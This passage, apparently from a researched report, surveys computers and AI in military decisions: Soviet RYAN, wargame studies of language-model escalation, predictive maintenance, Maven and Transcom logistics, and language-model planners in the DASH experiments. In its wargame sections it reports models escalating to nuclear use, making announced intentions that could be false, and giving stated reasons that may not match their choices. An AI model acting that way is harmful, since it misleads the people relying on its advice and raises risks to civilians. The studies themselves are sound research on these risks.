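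### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

The Soviet Union also used a computer to help judge its opponent, but to warn of an attack rather than to test plans. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to look for signs of these preparations under a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

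Part of the effort was a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, described it in a 1990 report declassified in 2015. According to the board, the model used about 40,000 weighted items, based on the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed American strength at 100. A Soviet score of 60 was supposed to be safe, while a score below 40 would mean dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

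A figure like 45 depends heavily on how its components are weighted. Suppose a country scores 40 for its economy and 90 for its missiles. If the two count equally, its total is 65, which is above the safe level. If the economy counts for four-fifths of the total, the same country scores 50, which is well below the safe level.

Intelligence officers abroad supplied the other kind of input. Christopher Andrew, a British historian, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published the instructions Moscow sent to the London office in February 1983. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. They were also to watch blood-donor centres and report any rise in the price paid for blood, although British donors were unpaid. A later catalogue, preserved in the East German archives, lists 292 indicators.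 Headquarters was meant to compare the reports with normal conditions and warn the leadership if enough indicators had changed.

By Gordievsky's account, his colleagues did not expect an attack, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports then encouraged Moscow to ask for more. Such reporting can defeat a warning system. Suppose twenty offices report each week, and an honest officer would see something unusual one week in ten. Headquarters will expect two such reports a week and might treat eight as an alarm. If officers instead file something every other week to appear diligent, ten reports will arrive in an ordinary week, and a computer that counts them correctly will still give a false warning.

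Historians disagree about how much any of this mattered in November 1983, when the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Gordievsky thought the world had come dangerously close to war. The advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones also takes the danger seriously in *Able Archer 83* (2016). But Simon Miles, using Eastern European archives, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack and that RYAN was still far from a working warning system.

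Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during the exercise. This is consistent with real fear of an attack, but also with ordinary caution while a rival's forces practised for war nearby. No published document appears to show that RYAN's computer prompted the move. The evidence that RYAN was a flawed method is stronger than the evidence that it nearly caused a war, because the flaws are visible in its instructions. Under those instructions, officers had to report signs that an attack was coming but had little reason to report signs that it was not.

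### The first games with language models

Instead of writing an agent's rules by hand, a researcher can ask a language model what a country's leader does next. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*.

Each of their simulations had eight fictional countries, all played by copies of one model. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat, and a base version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, for a total of 150 simulations of 14 turns each. On every turn the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear attack, and another model described the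 consequences.

Each action added to an escalation score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary conduct, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and often built up arms. In the scenario with no initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. The base model was much more likely to use nuclear weapons than the four models with safety training, which rarely did.

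These points are a convention. Five acts of non-violent escalation together score 60, the same as one nuclear attack, so a country's total doesn't show whether anyone has died. Scoring a nuclear attack at 600 instead of 60 would also change how the models compared. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the same game. The models and the humans agreed considerably overall but differed on particular actions, and the models were more aggressive on some of these. The models' answers also changed with the instructions. When the researchers asked a model to write out a team's discussion first, the imaginary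 players hardly argued. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the model did.

Some retellings state the finding more strongly than the original. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes these models as "significantly more aggressive" than the human players. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) keeps the original wording, that their responses "can be more aggressive", which fits the mixed results better. The models in both studies are now outdated. *Human vs. Machine* includes a comparison with people, which most later work lacks.

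### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran much longer games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then announced an intention, which could be false, and chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number for his analysis, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack began at 850.

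At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic attack in 76 percent. The table below converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appeared fourteen times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
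|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the simulation's random accidents, which could replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as decisions to start an all-out war, but the main text makes clear that they were accidents.

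No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other reduced its own level of action only a quarter of the time.

The biggest change came when games had a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games set to end on a stated turn, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. In one game it acted cautiously for eighteen turns, then launched a wider nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and predicted a conventional attack.

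Payne thinks safety training gave GPT-5.2 a strong tendency to avoid escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could override. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the role of training. He also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so their effects cannot be fully separated from those of the scenarios. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

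### How much the scoring and the prompts explain

In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. If one side chooses an action that scores 80, an opponent that returns to the starting position, at 0, is 80 behind, while one that makes a minimal concession, at −5, is 85 behind. The concession can help only if it persuades the other side to ease off later. The models did not have these scores, but they received the updated territorial balance after each turn and could learn from it what kind of action gained territory.

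Escalation could also hurt a player, because nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces and accidents could make things worse. Players could hold back, as GPT-5.2 did, though it lost. Still, the absence of concessions is much less surprising in a game that penalises them. In a real crisis a concession can bring a direct reward, such as an agreement to withdraw missiles, and leaders may value avoiding war more than any territory.

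The prompts also encouraged risk-taking and quick action. Payne based his two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The briefing for one leader described him as unpredictable, dramatic and ready to take risks. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool, it was partly repeating its brief, and Claude wrote something similar when it played the same leader. Some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and the models cited this as a reason to act at once.

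Payne replies that all the models received the same profiles, played both sides and still behaved differently. This is a good reason to think the differences between models were real, but it doesn't explain why nuclear use was high across all of them, which a shared prompt could have caused. Even the differences are based on small numbers, as Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in only three more appearances than GPT-5.2.

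In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models for written responses to a crisis instead of choices from a list. Answers to the same question often differed in substance, and rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that all of Payne's games were in English and investigates whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. If they can, results from English-only games reflect the language as well as the model.

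### Fiction, strategy books and the missing humans

The writing about nuclear crises in a language model's training data is unrepresentative of the subject. Governments have gone decades without using nuclear weapons, but that restraint gives writers little dramatic material. Novelists favour eventful plots, and Cold War strategists wrote at length about how a limited nuclear war might be fought. In the 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues, the base version of GPT-4 once gave the opening text of a *Star Wars* film as its reasoning. Payne suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that strategic writing which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable may have influenced his models. A model may also have classified the scenario as a game and chosen moves to win it, as a human player might.

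Payne had no human players, so the 95 percent figure could mean that the models are reckless or that the game pushes players to escalate. He compares the models with the record since 1945, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon in war, but nobody has faced his scenarios in real life. The right comparison would be people playing the same game under the same rules, and they might not be very restrained, since they know that nobody dies in a game. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with senior officials among the players, limited nuclear strikes grew into a general nuclear war, according to the strategist Paul Bracken.

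A larger tournament could cheaply resolve some of these doubts. Payne has published his code, and he says some follow-up work is under way. The three models he used already have successors, and it is not known whether the newer models play the same way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of advanced models beyond escalation to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Those decisions matter here because in some of them restraint can be the winning move.

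### Would anyone use a model this way?

A defender of language models could accept all of these results and still say that they have little to do with real advice, because the games test a job that no one intends to give the software. Payne himself writes that no one proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions. On this view, a model used as an adviser would summarise reports or list options for an officer, rather than command a country for forty turns. Other people would argue with its answers, and a president would decide.

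The objection is right about the headline figures, because a 95 percent rate of nuclear use in Payne's games does not show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a staff officer. Some of the other findings may apply more readily to advice. If a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, a staff that tested it only without time pressure would have learned little about the advice it gives when an answer is due in twenty minutes. Researchers can test for this effect directly by giving a model the same request for advice with and without time pressure and comparing its answers with those of human staff officers.

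The objection also leaves out a more likely use, which is to have a language model play the enemy while people test their own plan. The games closely resemble that task. Suppose a staff uses one of Payne's models as Red and finds that the staff's own limited strike provokes nuclear retaliation in most runs. The staff may drop the strike, perhaps wisely, but its evidence would be how a commercial chatbot behaves after a short briefing about a foreign leader. A more passive model might make the same strike look safe.

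RAND's analysts had a similar problem with their Ivans, but they could find the rule that produced a strange move, argue about it with a specialist on the Soviet Union, and change it. A language model gives fluent reasons for its moves, but those reasons may not be what produced them. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, and then chose restraint again. An analyst could rewrite the prompt to get a different opponent, but *Human vs. Machine* found that even describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths did not reliably change what the models did.

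## How is machine learning used in military logistics now?

Armed forces use machine learning to predict which equipment will fail, to forecast how many parts and munitions they will need, and to track shipments so that planners can reroute them. Logistics is one of the easier parts of military planning in which to use and test machine learning because armed forces have decades of records of broken pumps, spare-parts orders and late cargo flights, whereas they have no past nuclear wars on which to train a model.

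### Training a model to predict failures

Mechanics have traditionally replaced a part after a fixed number of hours or when it broke. Fixed schedules waste parts that would have lasted longer, while waiting for a failure can leave an aircraft stranded far from its spares. Predictive maintenance is meant to identify the parts that will need attention soon. *Predictive Maintenance Defined* (Stevenson, 2023) gives the official US definition, which covers both monitoring equipment and analysing past records, so a maintenance programme can be predictive without using any machine learning.

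Suppose an air force wants a model that predicts hydraulic pump failures. The developer collects sensor readings from every flight and reduces them to a few numbers, such as the strongest vibration and the lowest pressure. She uses repair records to find out when each pump failed, and labels all flights in the 30 days before a failure "failing soon" and the others "healthy". She then trains a model to give high scores to the flights labelled "failing soon" and low scores to the rest. She also chooses a threshold, and the software alerts mechanics whenever a pump scores above it.

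For the test, she has to hold back every flight of certain pumps. Holding back a random tenth of all flights would make the test too easy, because a failing pump gives almost the same readings on Monday and Tuesday. A model trained on Monday's flight would recognise Tuesday's without having learned much about failing pumps in general.

The repair records often cause more trouble than the sensors. A mechanic may remove a pump because it leaks, because its scheduled life is over, or because it blocks access to something else. If the record reads only "replaced", the developer may label healthy pumps as failing. When a mechanic replaces a pump early, the developer also can't know how long it would have lasted.

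Collecting more sensor data doesn't necessarily help. Tiedo Tinga, a Dutch maintenance researcher, told Defence and Security that engineers should start from a specific problem and add sensors suited to it. His own research relies mainly on vibration and motor current, because temperature and pressure are much less directly connected with wear.

The US Air Force has used machine learning to study part failures for several years. Host (2020) reported that it was adding 12 weapon systems, including the B-52H bomber and the C-17A transport, to a programme that does this. C3 AI, which supplies software for this work, describes the approach in *AI for Fleet Readiness Across the U.S. Department of Defense*. Its teams first calculated the average time between failures for every aircraft component, to find the subsystems where prediction would help most. They then trained 30 models to estimate the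 probability of failure in those subsystems. The Air Force needs these models because an average can show that a type of pump is unreliable, but not which aircraft's pump will fail next.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly good model for predicting part failures can produce mostly false alerts, because most parts are healthy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts will fail in the next month, and a model catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would produce 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones.

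| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Will not fail | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Mechanics receive 65 alerts, and 16 of them, about one in four, are right. This is still much better than checking parts at random, which would find a failing one once in fifty tries. But a mechanic whose last three alerts led to healthy parts may well ignore the next one.

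Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model. The model classifies 947 of the 1,000 parts correctly, or 94.7 percent. A program that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would classify 980 correctly, or 98 percent.

A smaller share of alerts are correct when failures are rarer. If the same 20 failures occur among 10,000 parts, the model still catches 16 but also flags 499 healthy parts, so only 3 percent of its alerts are correct. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the model will then usually miss more failures. With a higher threshold, the model might flag 22 of the original 1,000 parts, 12 of them correctly, and miss eight failures instead of four.

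Whether the alerts are worth having depends on how long each check takes. If an unexpected failure takes 40 hours more than a planned repair, catching 16 failures saves 640 hours. At two hours a check, following up all 65 alerts takes 130 hours, and the model is clearly useful. If mechanics have to spend ten hours dismantling the aircraft to reach each part, the checks take 650 hours, and the unit would be slightly better off without the alerts.

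Using the model also makes it harder to evaluate. Once a mechanic has replaced a flagged part, nobody can see whether it would have failed. An air force can test the removed parts on a bench, or compare squadrons that use the model with similar ones that don't, but it has to plan this before the mechanics start acting on the alerts.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, and in 2007 it told the armed services to fund the practice and put someone in charge of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had made limited progress until recently. They were trying out predictive maintenance on some weapon systems, but did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts.

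Officials gave GAO examples of improvements, including cases in which a warning may have prevented an accident to an Apache helicopter or an F/A-18 fighter. They acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience and that the services generally had no measures for judging the results. The services therefore could not say whether they had saved any of the nearly $90 billion a year the Pentagon was spending to maintain weapon systems.

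Some of the obstacles were unrelated to the models. If a supply system lets a unit order a part only after the old one breaks, an accurate forecast is little help to the mechanic. GAO reported that the services had begun to let units order parts early, and that temporary exemptions allowed units to spend the hours they saved on other overdue work.

GAO made 16 recommendations. The table gives their status in January 2026, when the services had completed nine.

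| What GAO asked for | Army | Navy | Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| A plan for adopting it | Done | Done | Open | Done |
| Numerical measures and goals | Open | Done | Open | Open |
| Regular monitoring of results | Open | Done | Open | Open |

All four services have put an organisation in charge of predictive maintenance, but only the Navy has met GAO's recommendations to measure and monitor the results. Its measures include the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour. These are sensible because unscheduled hours should fall by more than scheduled hours rise if the forecasts work. The Army expected to work on its measures in 2027. The Air Force had planned to finish its own by the end of 2025 but had sent GAO no update. GAO counts a recommendation as done when a plan or procedure exists,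 so meeting the recommendations does not show that the Navy's equipment breaks down less often.

### How many spare parts to pack

A deploying squadron takes a kit of spare parts. Too few parts can ground aircraft, and too many take up airlift space needed for other cargo. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares several machine-learning models with the Air Force's existing software for stocking these kits, using data from the A-10C attack aircraft.

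According to Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024), the existing software estimates how many of each part will fail within 30 days, calculates likely shortages from the stock on hand, and works out how many aircraft those shortages would ground. It then lists the parts to buy, starting with those that would do most to keep aircraft flying.

The failure estimate uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often independent events occur when only their average rate is known. If a squadron's pumps fail twice a month on average, the formula gives these chances for any one month:

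| Failures in the month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 5% |

A kit with two pumps matches average monthly demand but runs short in about a third of months. With four pumps, it runs short in about one month in twenty.

A learned model might improve on the average by also using factors such as the age of the aircraft or the climate at the destination. Rare failures are hard to predict. If a part has failed three times in ten years, the model has only three failures to learn from, and it can be right almost every month by always predicting "no failure".

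As one remedy, the RAND researchers suggested changing how training penalises mistakes, so that the model tends to predict too many failures rather than too few. For example, a developer could make each missing part count ten times as much as each surplus one. For the pump in the table, the best choice would then be to pack four, although the average is only two. The researchers also advised using AI only to estimate failures. This seems right, because ordinary software can already do the calculations in the later steps, while a learned model would have to approximate them from examples.

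An earlier study, *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), evaluated a wide range of techniques for LMI, a consulting firm, and also found that sparse data limited how well they worked. The two studies are among the more useful evidence on military demand forecasting because they tried the methods on a defined problem.

Official statements are more optimistic. According to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Director Mark Simerly Discusses AI in Military Logistics* (2026), the head of the Defense Logistics Agency called AI "the new gunpowder" in February 2026. One of his generals said it would let the agency prepare for surges in demand instead of reacting to them. Both were describing intentions, and neither gave a figure for how accurate the agency's forecasts are.

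### Forecasting ammunition

Demand for ammunition depends less on past averages than on what commanders intend to do next and how the enemy responds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study, describes how the US Army supplies its artillery. Planners forecast how much the guns will fire, collect reports of what each unit has left, write an order, and plan the deliveries. They do much of this work using spreadsheets, slides, emails and phone calls.

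Reports of remaining stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, which can ruin a good forecast. Suppose an artillery battalion reports 1,200 rounds and expects to fire 400 a day. Its ammunition should last three days and a delivery takes two, so a planner relying on the report could wait a day before sending more. But if the report was old and the battalion has only 700 rounds, it will run out after 1.75 days. The delivery will arrive at the end of day 3, leaving the guns without ammunition for more than a day. A correct count would have prevented this, but a better forecast of how much the battalion would fire would not have.

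Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would continuously update a draft ammunition order for a commander to review and send. The combined tool doesn't exist yet, though the Army is working on digital stock reports. They expect writing the software to be easier than getting the data, much of which sits in files that individual units keep in their own formats.

Charles River Analytics describes a related project of its own in *Knowledge-based Ammunition Logistics (KAML)*. The project tries to estimate how much ammunition tanks have used and when they need more, including in places without a data connection. Such estimates could be used when a crew is too busy to report, but someone would still have to compare them with real counts to know how far to trust them.

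A forecast can also come too late to increase supplies. The Hoover Institution estimates that replacing the most depleted US munitions after the 2026 war with Iran could take up to 64 months. A perfect forecast on the first day of that war could have helped commanders ration their missiles, but the government would have needed it about five years earlier to buy more.

### How Maven joins data together

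Much of the recent American work on logistics runs on the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with intelligence work. The platform is best known for speeding up target selection.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Many of these sources use incompatible formats. To deal with this, Palantir uses a software layer it calls an ontology, which links records in different databases to the real aircraft, port or unit they describe.

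Suppose a cargo aircraft appears in a flight tracker under its tail number, in a scheduling system under a mission number, and in a cargo database under its airfield and departure time. The ontology links all three records to the same aircraft. If the tracker then shows the aircraft diverting to another country, a logistics officer can immediately see that twelve pallets of medical supplies are on board and will be late, whereas previously she might have had to phone three offices to find out.

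The links can also be wrong. If the crew switches to a spare aircraft just before take-off and nobody updates the schedule, the software will show the medical supplies on an aircraft that never left. Everyone using the platform will see the same mistake, as with the merged database at Omaha.

Matching records in this way is mostly database work. Maven uses machine learning to recognise objects in images, and its language models summarise documents and answer questions. According to CSIS, the language model had been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Different models can answer the same question differently, so the Pentagon would need to retest any logistics tool whose model was replaced.

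### From intelligence to supply

The Army began experimenting with Maven in 2020, and the first test did not go especially well. By October 2024, the Army was using AI for domestic disaster relief. *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (Wentling, 2024) describes a system that helped responders decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed. *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (Defense Daily, 2025) reports that US Transportation Command adopted Maven in 2025, largely because its commander, General Randall Reed, pushed for it.

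The number of Maven users has grown very quickly. According to CSIS, it was more than 20,000 in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. These figures show that people have access to Maven and want it, but not how many use it for logistics or whether it has improved their work.

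By September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was listing logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among Maven's new uses. ExecutiveGov (2026) also reports that he said the Iran war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes his estimate that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems.

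Later that month, Stanley was more cautious. He told the conference Harper covered that the department was good at tactical uses of data, but not at connecting its supply chains all the way back to procurement. He said his office was working on this challenge, so the spread to supply was still at an early stage. The Air Force was at a similar point with airlift. EIN Presswire's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon* describes a week of work on prototypes to predict what units will need and recommend flights to deliver it, but gives no test results.

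Other countries use Maven too. NATO bought a version in 2025 for the command that runs its operations, and CSIS lists NATO allies among the platform's users but doesn't say whether they use it for supply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention comparable systems in Ukraine and Israel, as well as experiments in China. They note that such systems usually support targeting.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

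On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign with Israel against Iran. Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and struck American bases, so Transportation Command had to change many of its routes. In 1990 the command had received DART, still a prototype, in the middle of a deployment. This time it put the programmers in the same room as the people running the operation.

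Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, gives the fullest account in Vincent (2026), *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Its data scientists and engineers normally sat in a different building and received requests by email. The command's leaders moved them onto the floor of the operations centre, where they could watch the movements and the attacks on the screens. Operators brought them problems, and they had to produce a first working version of a solution within 24 hours, then improve it as users commented.

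Samuelson said they built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, all connected to Maven. That speed is plausible because much of the data was already linked in Maven, so a new application could be a fairly small addition. One tool searched incoming State Department cables, which ran to hundreds of pages, and summarised any that might affect transport, such as reports that a country had restricted flights over its territory.

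Another tool gave General Reed a summary of the previous 24 hours, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said the tool produced it in about 15 seconds, while four or five people had previously needed hours. If they needed three hours each, the tool would save 12 to 15 hours of work a day. His comparison covers only speed, not accuracy.

Even a count of late flights depends on how "late" is defined. If planners reroute an aircraft and it lands eight hours after its original time but ten minutes before its revised one, the software could count it as late or on time. In a war with constant rerouting, that choice could make the same day look like a crisis or a success. The command could test the tool by having its staff keep writing the old summary for a month and comparing it with the software's.

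The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* looked for a second source for the number of applications but found none, and notes that the original report gave no independent verification of the time savings. It mentions a July 2026 article in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that described AI agents assessing other airfields after Spain blocked access early in the war. That article supports the general picture, but its information also came from Samuelson.

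In an earlier DefenseScoop report, *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (April 2026), Reed described sending aircraft through alternative airfields and spreading out fuel stores. He said that information technology and "some 'smart' systems" had helped his staff develop options faster. He gave no figures, so the report can't be used to check the numbers, and as head of the command he was not an independent source either.

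According to The Vanguard USA, Samuelson said that about half of the 33 tools remained in use, which may be his most informative figure. Most of the planning prototypes of the 1980s and 1990s never reached lasting use. The tools still in use could include the munitions and fuel tools he described, though he said that many details were classified. Losing half is acceptable for programs written in a day, provided that someone removed the failed ones before anyone relied on them.

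It is harder to tell whether the tools improved deliveries. The Hoover Institution credits the United States with reasonable competence in wartime logistics, but adds that the campaign never became a large conventional war. Its assessment does not separate the effect of software from that of experienced staff and plentiful aircraft. An Air Force staff-college student draws a less reassuring lesson from the same war in a paper summarised in Air University's *Epic Fury*, arguing that the Air Force needs to build supply data into its air operations centres so that improvised coordination does not cause a mission to fail.

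### Routes that an enemy cannot predict

In September 2026 Reed said he also wanted AI to help randomise supply routes, whereas logistics software is usually meant to make them more efficient. Lawrence (2026) reports in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* that Reed said supply systems designed for perfect efficiency had become a "self-induced vulnerability", because an enemy with good data and its own AI can learn their patterns.

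Suppose three routes to a base take 10, 11 and 13 hours. Software that minimises travel time will always choose the 10-hour route, and an enemy who can watch only one road will soon learn which one to watch. If planners instead choose among the three at random with equal probability, the average journey takes about 11.3 hours, 13 percent longer than the fastest route, but the enemy meets only a third of the convoys. Choosing at random needs no machine learning, but a learned model could help to estimate how dangerous each route is, and so how often to use it.

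Reed also listed scarce data and flawed synthetic data among the problems his command still faces, and warned that enemies might manipulate the algorithms. In the three-route example, an enemy could plant false reports that two of the routes are blocked, and the software would then send every convoy down the third.

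## Can language models draft military plans well enough to use?

Most of the logistics tools that run on Maven find and summarise information. Several American programmes now give language models the harder job of drafting plans. SIPE-2 checked each action against conditions its programmers had specified, but a language model can write down any action. Developers therefore add software to test the model's drafts, and a person accepts or rejects whatever passes.

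### How a language-model planner works

Suppose a staff has to land a battalion and 900 tons of equipment on an island by day 6. The software first collects the order, the map, the list of forces and some relevant doctrine. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software selects passages and often turns the map into a table of places and distances. Anything left out never reaches the model, so if the harbour depths appear only on a chart the software can't read, the model may invent a plausible number.

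The model then drafts several courses of action. In one, the battalion lands at the eastern harbour on day 5. A rule checker compares this draft with a database and finds that the ship needs nine metres of water but the harbour has only seven. It rejects the draft and returns the reason to the model. The model moves the landing to the western harbour and adds a 40-kilometre drive, and the new draft passes.

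Next, a simulator runs the plan a hundred times against an imagined enemy, and the ship arrives on time in 70 of the runs. The staff can compare this with the result for another draft, in which half the battalion flies. That figure of 70 is only as reliable as someone's guess about how many aircraft the enemy has and how it would use them.

Finally, an officer reads the remaining plans. She happens to know that the island's government closed the western harbour to foreign warships last week. Nobody had entered this in the database, so the software could not find the problem.

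| Part | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input software | Missing documents, blank fields | Old or false facts in the right format |
| Language model | Conflicts between passages of text, options the staff overlooked | Quantities, timing, anything absent from its input |
| Rule checker | Breaches of recorded limits, such as depth, range and weight | Limits that nobody recorded |
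| Simulator | Plans that fail against the enemy it models | Enemies that behave differently |
| Person | Political limits, recent news, a poor fit with the commander's aims | Small errors in a long plan, especially under time pressure |

When rejected drafts go back to the model, it revises until one passes, so any remaining faults are ones the checker doesn't test for. Suppose a checker passes every workable draft and catches nine out of ten unworkable ones. If 70 of 100 drafts are workable, 73 pass, and three of those, or about 4 percent, are unworkable. On a harder problem, where only ten of 100 are workable, 19 pass, and nine of those, or nearly half, are unworkable. The checker is therefore much less useful on hard problems, where a staff most needs help.

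*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early language-model planner from the Army Research Laboratory. The planner put excerpts from doctrine into the model's instructions along with the mission, which a commander could supply as text or images. It produced its first courses of action within seconds and revised them when the commander commented. Goecks tested it in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II against a human expert and programs that had learned by trial and error over many simulated battles.

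Researchers can play out a plan in a game and see who wins, which nobody did with CADET's schedules. But a game leaves out many of the reasons real plans fail, since its units obey at once and the program has exact data on what each one can do. The language models of early 2024 are long out of date, so COA-GPT now matters mainly for its design, which later tools largely share.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

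The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in 2025. In each, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one step of battle management (directing aircraft and weapons during a fight). The plans these tools produce cover the next few minutes or hours rather than a whole campaign. The Air Force has not said how many of the tools used language models, so the results apply to machine-made plans in general.

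Edwards (2025) reports in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that the first experiment concerned the "perceived actionable entity" function, roughly the step of recognising that something needs a response. The Air Force claimed that AI made this step seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, the tools recommended which weapon to use against a target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that they responded in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Apparently 70 percent of the tool's recommendations were valid, and Henley reports an estimate that one change to an algorithm would have raised that share to over 90 percent.

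A few days after the Air Force published this account, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, gave reporters a more guarded one, saying that the machine-made courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

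His remark is consistent with the official account. Human crews also recommend things that won't work, so a tool can match them and still be wrong quite often. The remark also has no bearing on the much better validity figure the Air Force published in January 2026, which came from DASH-3, a later experiment with a different task.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| When | Summer 2025 | September 2025 |
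| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action for a battle problem |
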